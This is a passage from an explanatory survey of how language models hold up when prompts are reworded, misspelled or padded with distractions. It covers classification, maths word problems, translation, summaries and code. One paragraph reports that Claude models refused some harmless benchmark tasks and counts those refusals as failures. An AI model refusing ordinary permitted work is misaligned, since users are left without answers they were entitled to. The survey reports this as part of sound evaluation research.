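Some older results fit this explanation too. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, attacks on the instruction reduced Vicuna's sentiment accuracy by 83 percent on average. That leaves an accuracy of at most 17 percent on a task where guessing gets 50. Misunderstanding the reviews would not normally produce such a low score, so many replies probably contained neither label.

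Deniz and colleagues may have had the same problem. They report that a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 2.6 on adversarial robustness, compared with 56.9 for the original. They say the training made the model overconfident and brittle. But random guessing would score above 40 on these tasks, so most replies probably contained no label that the scoring program could use. They also found that the two models' internal states after reading the prompt were almost unrelated, which we would expect if one was about to name a label and the other was about to start a long chain of reasoning.

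Ganesh and colleagues confirmed that a reasoning model scored zero in the intent study because its reasoning used up the 20 tokens allowed for the reply before it reached an answer.

A reply that a company's software can't read as a label is still a failure, but it can be fixed with a longer output limit, a better parser or a fixed output format. Misunderstanding a reworded question needs a different fix. Testers can often distinguish these problems by comparing the score with random guessing and counting the replies that contain no valid label. In *DecodingTrust*, one prompt warned GPT-3.5 that the text might contain deliberate errors. Its accuracy on altered texts fell by 14.4 points, while the share of answers outside the permitted labels rose by 7.2 points. Many of these answers described the sentence as jumbled or unclear, which may have been true.

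Scoring doesn't explain all the variation between prompt templates, though. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, using one model per benchmark. On 27 percent of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 48 percent. They nevertheless conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

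Both descriptions can be defended, because one concerns overall accuracy and the other concerns individual answers. The people's verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of ratings, of 0.81 across the templates. This implies that the verdicts for two randomly chosen templates differed on at most about 9 percent of the questions. Many of those differences cancel out in the overall accuracy, so a leaderboard hardly changes, but a user can still get a wrong answer because of how a question is worded. Scoring produced most of the huge swings in accuracy, while individual answers varied to a smaller degree. Some of that smaller variation may be run-to-run, since the study doesn't report repeated runs of the same template.

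Model judges are also sensitive to the wording of their own prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, under two equivalent prompts, GPT-4o mini preferred the same response on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on seven of ten. Choosing the better of two responses, as those judges did, is harder than checking a reply against a known answer. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge for this easier task on one benchmark, the accuracies barely changed.

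### Sentiment, toxicity and topic labels

The evidence is best for two-label sentiment classification. The later models in the table get between 66 and 85 percent of AdvGLUE's altered sentences right. Those sentences were selected because they fooled other models, so accuracy on ordinary reviews with a few typing errors should be higher. The choice of labels also matters, because when GPT-4 gave an answer outside the permitted labels, it often called the sentence neutral, which can be reasonable for a review with garbled wording.

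The test on intents is the closest large test for topic labels, and it suggests that the list of labels deserves as much attention as the model. For 21 of the 41 models, the most common error was labeling a request to play music as a question about music. When labels overlap, a small change in wording can easily change which one a model chooses. Results for two clearly opposed labels, such as positive and negative, are therefore a poor guide to a system with 60 categories.

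The evidence is weakest for toxicity detection. AdvGLUE, *PromptRobust* and the intent study don't include it. *METAL* does, but it tested only models from 2023. Deniz and colleagues measure whether models write toxic text, not whether they recognise it. This is a serious gap because moderation systems face deliberate misspellings.

None of these studies tested the largest commercial models of late 2026 on any of the three kinds of label. They probably do better than the small models in the table, but larger or more expensive models are not always more robust. For example, Gemma 4 31B, whose weights anyone can download, scored higher on AdvGLUE than every commercial model that Deniz and colleagues tested except Gemini 3 Flash.

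## What tests have found on questions and reasoning problems

Answers to reasoning problems are usually numbers or short phrases that a program can check, so scoring is easier than in classification. It is harder to be sure that a changed problem is as difficult as the original and still has one right answer. The best-known tests start from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021.

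### Irrelevant sentences

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues built the GSM-IC test by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Maria uses an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the question is how much she spends on soap in a year. The added sentence says her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. Codex, an OpenAI model, correctly answered $48 without that sentence but answered $96 with it.

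When the prompt included an example with step-by-step reasoning, Codex solved 95 percent of the original problems but only 72 percent of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. The sample had about 40 versions of each problem, each with a different added sentence, and Codex solved every version for only 6 percent of the problems. Splitting each problem into smaller questions and taking the most common of 20 answers raised the average on altered problems to 93 percent and the share of problems solved in every version to 45 percent.

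Some of the fall from 95 to 72 percent probably comes from how the researchers chose the problems. They kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, which favours lucky successes that may not recur once the text changes in any way. But this selection can't explain why the type of added sentence mattered. Codex solved 81 percent of the problems when the added sentence was off topic, such as one about a shoe size, and 63 percent when it was on topic.

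Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised the average from 72 to 78 percent. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later generated problems with precisely controlled distractions. They found that the distractions affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic, and that training on strong distractions helped.

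### Changed names, numbers and clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models. They also made versions with extra clauses that affect the answer, and a set called GSM-NoOp in which each problem has an added clause that is irrelevant to the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models.

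| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |

Adding relevant clauses to a problem makes it longer and changes its answer. For instance, a question about the price of a phone call is extended with a second price cut and then a discount. Because these versions are harder, a lower score on them doesn't show that the model is sensitive to wording.

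Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. One of their arguments was that scores varied between the 50 sets even though only names and numbers had changed. Phi-3.5 mini's scores varied by about 15 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that this much variation is expected by chance. If a model has an 82 percent chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The measured standard deviation for Phi-3.5 mini was 3.4 points.

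In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to critics that a model which truly understood a problem would solve it every time, whatever names it used. Gemma 2 9B didn't, even when only the names changed. This is a fair criticism of individual answers, but it doesn't show that the average score falls. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that, under their critics' assumptions, the falls in average score would not be statistically significant.

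The new problems may also have been harder because some used larger numbers. One original problem was about 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5 mini would get all the sums right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 percent with numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, although it comes from a single template.

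Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models and confirmed that the new problems had larger numbers on average. After accounting for some templates being harder than others, they found a statistically significant change in eight of the 20 models, whereas chance alone would produce about one. When they also accounted for the size of the numbers, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

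The cause of the drop seems to differ between models. For Phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests larger numbers were the problem. For Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, the size of the numbers didn't explain the drop, and Długosz and colleagues suspect these two relied on patterns from their training data. With only 100 templates, the test could easily have missed small drops in the other models.

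All the models in that reanalysis had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent. GPT-4o, one of the stronger models in the original study, scored almost the same on the new problems as on the old ones. Models may handle these changes better in English than in other languages. According to Mila's page for the researcher Kosei Uemura, MGSM-Pro applies the same method in nine languages, and changing the digits caused large drops in scores in many languages with little training text.

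### Was the irrelevant clause irrelevant?

GSM-NoOp caused the largest drops. In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Some of the published examples are less clear. In one, the question is how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer leaves out the donation, but the "if" suggests that it should count, and o1-preview and o1-mini counted it. In another, a shopper wants to know what to pay now, given that prices were 10 percent lower last year. Here o1-preview made a clear mistake by taking 10 percent off today's prices.

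*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests how much this ambiguity matters. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, never released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for the test. Across all 945 usable problems, scores dropped about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0 to 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

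This test used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, so newer models can't fully explain the smaller drop. But the filter may have made the test too easy. If a clause is likely to mislead the tested model, the checking model may also judge it relevant, and the filter then removes the most effective distractions along with the unfair ones. The two models that checked the clauses often disagreed (a kappa of 0.32), and 117 problems are too few to rule out a drop of several points. Human judgements of the rejected clauses would be better evidence than another model's.

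### Humanity's First Exam

The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026. It has 136 families of four related prompts, and each of 18 models attempted every prompt six times. The prompts cover tasks such as following a formatting rule, reordering a string, tracking an object through several moves and counting things in a picture.

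The table shows the average chance of success on one attempt, on all four attempts at the same prompt, and on all 16 attempts at a family of prompts, four at each prompt (the family pass^4 score).

| Model | One attempt (%) | Four attempts at one prompt (%) | All 16 attempts in a family (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
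| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models get 96 to 98 percent right on one attempt but average 85.8 percent on whole families. Much of that gap arises because small error rates compound over 16 attempts. A model with a 99 percent chance of being right on each independent attempt has about an 85 percent chance of getting all 16 right. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt but 29.4 points behind on families.

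If failures were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8 percent would give a family score of about 70 percent, but its actual score is 92.4 because its failures are concentrated in a few prompts that it gets wrong nearly every time. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Repeating the question and taking the most common answer can help only with the prompts that a model sometimes gets right.

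Failing one prompt does little to predict whether a model will fail the others in its family. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt in a family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three prompts together produced 11 wrong answers.

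The prompts in a family are similar but separate questions, not rewordings of the same one. One family asks for the colours of certain letters in a picture of words. The first prompt asks about the second letter of each word, another about the third letter and another about the vowels, and each has a different picture and a different answer. Kelly and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty equal, and on average the original prompts and their variants were about equally hard. But a single variant can still be harder than the others in its family, so the family score measures reliability across similar questions rather than consistency under changes that preserve meaning.

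### Text and images

Two models acting as judges classified most of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. The share was 73 percent with Claude Fable 5.2 as the judge and 72 percent with Gemini 4 Carbon, although only 58 percent of the prompts include an image.

The top nine models scored 83 to 97 percent on the 57 text-only families and 64 to 89 percent on the 79 families with images. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97 percent on text, losing the equivalent of about two families.

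The overall ranking can mislead anyone choosing a model for text, so the text scores are a better guide. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is tenth overall with 68.9 percent, two places below GPT-6.1 Terra with 76.4 percent. Calculated from these totals and the reported gaps between text and image scores, Hydrogen's scores were about 95 percent on text and 50 percent on images, while Terra's were about 83 and 72 percent.

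Some of the remaining errors, 8 percent of the wrong answers, resemble those on GSM-NoOp. In these, the model solved the familiar version of a riddle or accepted a false premise instead of using the changed detail. The smallest models made most of the mistakes in carrying out simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such mistakes, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer.

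### The effect of reasoning effort

Many current models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Kelly and colleagues ran all 18 models at both a low and a high setting. The table gives family scores in percent.

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1 | 80.5 |
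| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3 | 67.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.1 | 63.0 |

More effort mainly makes a model succeed more consistently on prompts it can already solve. GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts at a prompt was 97.9 percent at both effort settings. Its chance of succeeding all four times rose from 90.7 percent at the lower setting to 97.5 percent at the higher one.

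Extra effort raised scores most on tasks with definite steps. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual tasks. Across all the models, extra effort added about 29 points on prompts with strict instructions and 2 points on counting objects in pictures.

Models do different amounts of reasoning at the "low" effort setting, which may explain some of the differences in their results. At that setting, Gemini 4 Neon used an average of 787 reasoning tokens and Gemini 4 Carbon used 29. But GPT-6 Astra used 65 and lost just 2.5 points, so a tester can't predict the effect from the number of tokens. Testers should always report the effort setting with robustness results for these models, since changing it can affect the results more than switching models.

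### What the family scores can't tell a user

The scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday requests, because the researchers selected prompts that models had failed. At least one of five models from early 2026 had to fail each original prompt at least once in four attempts, and the variants had to meet a similar condition. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the selection didn't target them directly, but it favoured the kinds of task that were hard for the earlier models.

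The prompts are also slightly harder for people than the exam's name suggests. Four people attempted each original prompt without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers kept only prompts that at least three of them solved. Individual answers to the remaining prompts were right 90.8 percent of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on one attempt. Nobody measured how often a person would get 16 out of 16.

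Refusals count as failures, which affects only Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6 percent of its runs, which lowered its family score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable, since the tasks are harmless and the user gets no answer, but a refusal is a different fault from a wrong answer. For Claude Fable 5.2, treating refusals, answers cut off by the length limit and technical errors as correct would raise the score from 73.7 to 76.9 percent.

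### Typing errors and changed options in small models

In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested the effect of typing errors, which *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't cover, on 12 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They put typos, doubled letters or missing letters into 10, 30 or 50 percent of the words in multiple-choice questions.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, typos in half the words lowered Phi-3.5 mini's accuracy from 68.7 to 58.1 percent, but Gemma 7B's only from 61.8 to 58.3 percent. Phi-4, the largest model, lost 6.8 points. With typos in 10 percent of the words, which is closer to what a careless writer might produce, Phi-4 lost 2.4 points. Doubled letters lowered accuracy less than typos or missing letters did, probably because the words were easier to recognise.

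The results also depended on the questions. On MuSR, a set of questions about long stories, the same heavy typos lowered Phi-4's score by almost 10 points, while an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B gained half a point. Small gains like this are probably noise. On GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, most of the models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

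One large gain looks like a measurement error. Gemma 2 2B scored 7.4 percent on the original questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 22.2 percent when a tenth of the words had typos. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing should score about 10 percent. The lower score on the original questions suggests that the scoring program failed to read many of the model's answers, though Kodavali and Singh treat the gain as robustness. Among the misspelled versions, the model's score fell as the typos increased, as it did for most of the other models.

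Kodavali and Singh also replaced the correct option with "None of these", which then became the right answer. On MMLU, Phi-4 fell from 77 to 34 percent and Llama 3.1 8B from 63 to 5 percent. On MuSR, where some questions have only two or three options, most models improved, and Llama 3.2 1B rose from 34 to 67 percent. But when "None of these" replaced a wrong option, the same model fell to 14 percent. It evidently chose "None of these" most of the time, whether or not it was right, and a tester who ran only the first version would have mistaken this for skill.

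## What tests have found on summaries, translations and code

Two good summaries or translations of the same text can share few words, and one wrong fact barely lowers the similarity of two long texts. He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, give an example from Zurich Zoo, whose website said in German that children up to 15 get in free on their birthday. Google Translate left out "on their birthday" but translated the rest correctly. Most similarity scores would rate that translation as close to a correct one, but it would mislead a family planning a visit.

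### Summaries, segment by segment

*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* tackles this problem by comparing outputs in pieces. The study used LoRA, which adapts a model by training a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. During this training, a penalty discourages the model from letting a change in the input alter any one part of the output too much. The calculation has four steps:

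1. Split the outputs for the original and altered inputs into segments at punctuation marks.
2. Represent each segment by the average of the model's internal states for its tokens.
3. Match the segments of one output to those of the other so that the total distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) is as small as possible.
4. Add the average drift to a second term that depends mostly on the worst segment:

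$$L = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u} d_u + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{u} e^{\beta d_u}$$

Here *U* is the number of segments and $d_u$ is the drift of segment *u*. As *β* increases, the second term approaches the largest drift. If nine segments drift by 0.02 and one drifts by 0.60, the average is only 0.078, which looks like a close match, but the largest drift shows that one segment changed a lot.

In training, the model processes the same reference summary twice, once with the original article and once with the altered one. The penalty therefore measures drift in the model's internal states, not differences between summaries it wrote freely, such as a changed fact that a reader would notice.

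The study compared this method with SMART, an older method that trains for consistency across the whole output. It altered the articles by adding typing errors and deleting words, by substituting synonyms, or by paraphrasing the text. The table shows how much the summaries of the original and altered articles differed in meaning, by an automatic score (lower is better).

| Model, training data and test data | Segment method | SMART |
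|---|---|---|
| BART, trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail news | 0.196 | 0.182 |
| BART, trained and tested on XSum news | 0.214 | 0.222 |
| T5, trained and tested on biomedical papers | 0.178 | 0.609 |
| Mistral 7B, trained and tested on biomedical papers | 0.553 | 0.488 |
| BART, trained on CNN/DailyMail, tested on biomedical papers | 0.187 | 0.333 |
| BART, trained on XSum, tested on CNN/DailyMail | 0.272 | 0.350 |

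The segment method's largest gain over SMART was with T5 on biomedical papers. It also beat SMART in both tests where the articles came from a different source than the training articles. In the other three comparisons, it was about equal to SMART or worse. The paper reports an 81 percent smaller loss of ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail, but both losses were under 1 percent. The 81 percent figure also seems to depend on letting gains and losses cancel, since averaging the sizes of the three changes gives about 60 percent.

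These results don't show which parts of a summary go wrong, because the study trained on segments but scored each summary as a whole, and it didn't count changed names, numbers or conclusions. The training used both a segment penalty and a limit on the size of the added weights. The study didn't test them separately, so we can't tell how much the segment penalty contributed.

The whole-text scores also conflicted, so a tester's preferred method would depend on which score they used. With T5 on biomedical papers, typing errors and deletions changed ROUGE-L by 32 percent for the segment method and 5 percent for SMART, but they changed 8 percent of the words in the segment method's summaries and 68 percent in SMART's.

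A tester can match the sentences of two summaries and report the worst pair's score alongside the average. Longer summaries have more chances of a bad match, so the tester needs to compare the worst score with a baseline from reruns of the unchanged article. An encoder can also score an instruction and its reversal as nearly identical, as in the audit by Frias. Splitting the text into sentences doesn't prevent this, so names, numbers and negations need a separate check.

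Scores designed to detect factual errors also need testing. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) rewrites summaries without changing their facts, for example by using a smaller vocabulary, and runs six of these scores on both versions. A large difference between the two results means the score is affected by style.

### Invented facts in open answers

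A metamorphic relation can help detect invented facts in a model's answer to an open question, even without an answer key. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) describes MetaQA, a method that changes the model's answer instead of the question. Suppose the answer is "Barcelona hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics". A model writes versions with the same meaning, such as "The 1992 Summer Games took place in Barcelona", and versions with the opposite meaning, such as "Barcelona did not host the 1992 Summer Olympics". It then judges whether each version is true. If the original answer is right, the model should judge the first kind true and the second kind false. Any other result is a warning that the answer may be invented.

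Like other consistency tests, this misses an error that the model makes however the statement is worded. Zheng and colleagues describe two alternatives that use outside evidence. Drowzee takes facts from sources such as Wikipedia, derives new ones by logical rules and tests the model on them. MetaRAG is for systems that retrieve documents before answering. It splits an answer into single claims, makes versions of each with the same and the opposite meaning, and checks them against the retrieved documents. This can catch a consistent mistake if the documents contradict it, but a false claim can pass if the documents are wrong.

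### Translation: change one word and compare the structure

The test by He and colleagues is based on the assumption that replacing one word with another of the same kind should not change the grammar of the translation. One of their examples is Google Translate's Chinese translation of "I live on campus with smart people".

1. **Change one word.** The program hides "smart" and has BERT suggest words that fit the gap, such as "cute" and "tall". They must be the same part of speech but needn't be synonyms.
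2. **Translate every version.**
3. **Parse the translations.** Another program labels the grammatical links between words, such as the link between an adjective and its noun.
4. **Compare the links.** For each type of link, the program counts how many each translation contains. It then adds up the differences from the translation of the original sentence.
5. **Report large differences.** If the total exceeds a threshold, a person checks the translations.

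The versions with "smart" and "cute" had the same structure in Chinese. The test flagged the version with "tall", which became "I live on campus, I am tall".

In 2019, He and colleagues tried this on 200 sentences from CNN articles. They confirmed errors in 64 of about 92 reports for Google Translate and 70 of 100 for Bing, so about 30 percent were false positives. A stricter threshold raised the share of Bing reports with real errors to 86 percent but produced fewer reports. The false positives came from odd replacements (such as "on the fact" for "on the way"), parsing mistakes, and correct translations with different structures, such as "10 years from now" and "after 10 years".

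Those results partly reflect how common translation errors were at the time. A report counted as correct if either translation contained any error, even one unrelated to the difference in structure. A simpler method that counted changed characters was right in 55 percent of reports for Google and 59 percent for Bing, so comparing the grammar raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points. The test tried about ten versions of each sentence, so the 64 and 70 confirmed reports don't mean that a third of ordinary translations were wrong.

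The structural test misses errors that leave the sentence structure intact, such as translating "tall" as "short". *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) found that it misses many such errors. The paper's own method links each word in the source to its counterpart in each translation and compares their meanings. This caught more errors and in most cases raised fewer false alarms.

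No one seems to have published a run of the structural test on a language model from 2025 or 2026, and the 2019 rates are a poor guide to what it would find. In *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024), GPT-4 scored 3.71 for major errors, while Seamless, a dedicated translation system, scored 17.35 and senior human translators scored 1.83. Fewer errors would also make the test's reports less reliable. Suppose the test once reported 70 real errors and 30 false alarms for a system. If the real errors fell to a fifth and the false alarms stayed the same, only 14 of 44 reports, about a third, would be real.

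*How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) notes that language models may also refuse to translate or surround the translation with extra text. Older translation systems didn't have this problem. A structural test would flag the extra text even if the translation was perfect. The instruction can matter too. In *How well do Large Language Models handle Machine Translation?*, 132 Czech readers rated translations from simple prompts higher than those from detailed prompts.

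Another approach is to check the part of a sentence that matters, using a pass/fail rule that any accurate translation must satisfy. Contributors to *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) submit such rules along with realistic inputs that current tools translate badly. For the zoo's sentence, a rule could require the translation to limit free entry to the child's birthday. Someone has to write each rule, but the same rule would work equally well for altered versions of the sentence.

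### Code from reworded requests

Code is easier to check than prose because a tester can run two programs and compare their results, even if the programs look different. In an example from *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model had to order tasks, given their start times and durations. For the original description, it wrote a program that sorts the tasks by duration. When the description had irregular capital letters, it wrote a longer program that simulates a clock.

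Liu and colleagues use the pair to show how a small change can redirect the model's reasoning, but neither printed program works when run. Suppose one task starts at minute 0 and takes 5 minutes, and another starts at minute 10 and takes 1 minute. The first program ignores the start times and puts the later task first. The second never removes a finished task from its list, so it runs forever. The capital letters replaced one wrong program with another, and a similarity score would not have shown that both were wrong.

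Liu and colleagues also found that asking six models to reason step by step did not reliably make them more robust. A model's uncertainty early in its output barely predicted whether the code would fail (a score of 0.55 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5).

HumanEval supplies tests for each of its 164 problems, so a pass rate is easy to calculate. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports these rates for CodeGen-16B, a model from 2022, with the altered scores taking the worst case over five versions of each request:

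| Request | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 30.5 |
| Swapped characters | 20.7 |
| Changed spacing | 17.7 |

Those are losses of 16 and 21 problems. They show that even spacing could matter, but results from a model this old are weak evidence about current ones.

According to *Brittlebench*, performance on HumanEval nearly collapsed when words in the requests were altered, because models copied the altered words into their code. If a model copies a misspelled function name, a test that calls the function by its correct name will fail even if the logic is right. A tester who wants to measure understanding should not alter names that the tests depend on.

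In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) look for the smallest rewording of a request that makes the code fail, rather than fixing the amount of change in advance. They sort altered requests by their distance from the original, run them in that order and stop at the first failure. Robustness was lower for complex tasks and for advanced topics such as multi-threading, in which parts of a program run at the same time. The four models they tested, including Codex and Llama 2, are old. The method is also vulnerable to run-to-run variation, because one unlucky output ends the search.

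Here too, total scores can stay nearly the same while individual results change. In *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o used written bug reports to write tests that would reproduce the bugs. In one collection, rephrasing the reports hardly changed the total number of bugs reproduced, but GPT-4o failed to reproduce about 16 percent of those it had reproduced from the original wording, and reproduced others it had missed. Reruns with the original reports would show how many of these changes were due to chance.

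Zheng and colleagues describe a way to check generated code when no tests exist. Their method paraphrases a request, generates a program from each version and compares the programs' outputs on automatically generated inputs. It doesn't need a correct solution, but it misses any mistake that all the programs share.

### Predicting what a program will output

Running a program also gives the right answers for another task, in which the model reads code and predicts its output. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested this on 684 programs from CruxEval, a public set of short Python functions, using each program's original input and ten changed ones. Changing the input usually changes the right answer, so this tests whether a model can apply the same code to new data.

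Their robustness measure is the accuracy on changed inputs minus the accuracy on original inputs, in percentage points. (Some code studies use a similar name, Robust Drop, for a relative fall.) The accuracy of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, fell by 19.5 points, from 99.1 to 79.6 percent. Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.3 points, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano also did about as well on the changed inputs as on the originals, so the changed inputs can't have been much harder in general.

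Spiess and colleagues also altered the programs and the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 99.1 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| Changed inputs | 79.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Original inputs, variables renamed | 75.8 | 93.9 | 98.4 |
| Original inputs, code rewritten without changing what it does | 76.4 | 87.9 | 95.8 |
| Original inputs, new prompt | 76.2 | 97.1 | 99.4 |
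| Changed inputs, new prompt | 76.0 | 96.9 | 99.3 |

The new prompt told the models to track the type of every variable and to report any error the program would raise. It closed GPT-5.2's gap between original and changed inputs, but only by lowering the score on the original inputs by 23 points, to the level of the changed ones. GPT-5.2 now wrongly predicted an error in about 4 percent of the cases it had previously got right. If those cases were spread evenly, they would explain only about 4 of the 23 points.

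Answer format probably did not cause the original gap, because both sets of inputs used the same format and the scoring program ignored differences in quotation marks and spacing.

GPT-5.2 scored 99 percent only when the program, input and prompt were all in their published form. Changing any one of them lowered its score to between 76 and 80 percent. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, so the lower range is probably a better estimate of its ability under these settings, although the study doesn't test for memorisation directly.

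The settings may also explain why GPT-5 Nano beat the larger GPT-5.2. Spiess and colleagues used each provider's default settings and don't report how much each model reasoned before answering. The original prompt told the models not to output anything extra, so if GPT-5.2 did little hidden reasoning by default, it had to trace the code almost in one step. Repeating the test at several reasoning-effort settings would test this explanation.

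Another failure did come mostly from the prompt. When an input would make the program crash, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15 percent of the time. The original prompt had instructions for giving an output value but none for errors. After Spiess and colleagues added an instruction and an example about errors, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 81 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 49 to 98 percent.

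GPT-5.2 got every input right for 56 percent of programs, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 97 percent. If GPT-5.2's mistakes on changed inputs had been independent, it would have got all ten right for only about 10 percent of programs, so its mistakes were concentrated in certain programs. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 59 percent when a run involved at most one decision, such as an "if" or a pass through a loop, and 34 percent when it involved more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model whose accuracy did not decline in this way.

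## Why misspelled input causes errors, and what repairs achieve

In Kodavali and Singh's tests, typing errors in a tenth of the words lowered the small model Phi-4's score on exam questions by only 2.4 points. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that attacked instructions in PromptRobust, report much larger losses in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* and try to explain them. In each selected word, they either replaced one character with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or swapped it with the next letter ("meltde"). In a third condition, they only added fillers such as "um".

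The four tasks were math word problems (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about everyday physics (PIQA) and choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag). The table gives average accuracy in percent with errors in a tenth of the words.

| Model | No errors | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
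| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

Swapped letters in arithmetic problems caused the largest losses. Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K fell from 84.5 to 56.9 percent with swapped letters, but only to 84.0 percent with fillers.

Neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. Each dataset had 100 examples in this test. If 15 to 20 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong, the 5.4-point difference has a 95 percent interval from roughly 0 to 11. The effect also varied by task. Reasoning raised the loss on HellaSwag from 6 to 23 points but halved it on PIQA, from 16 to 8.

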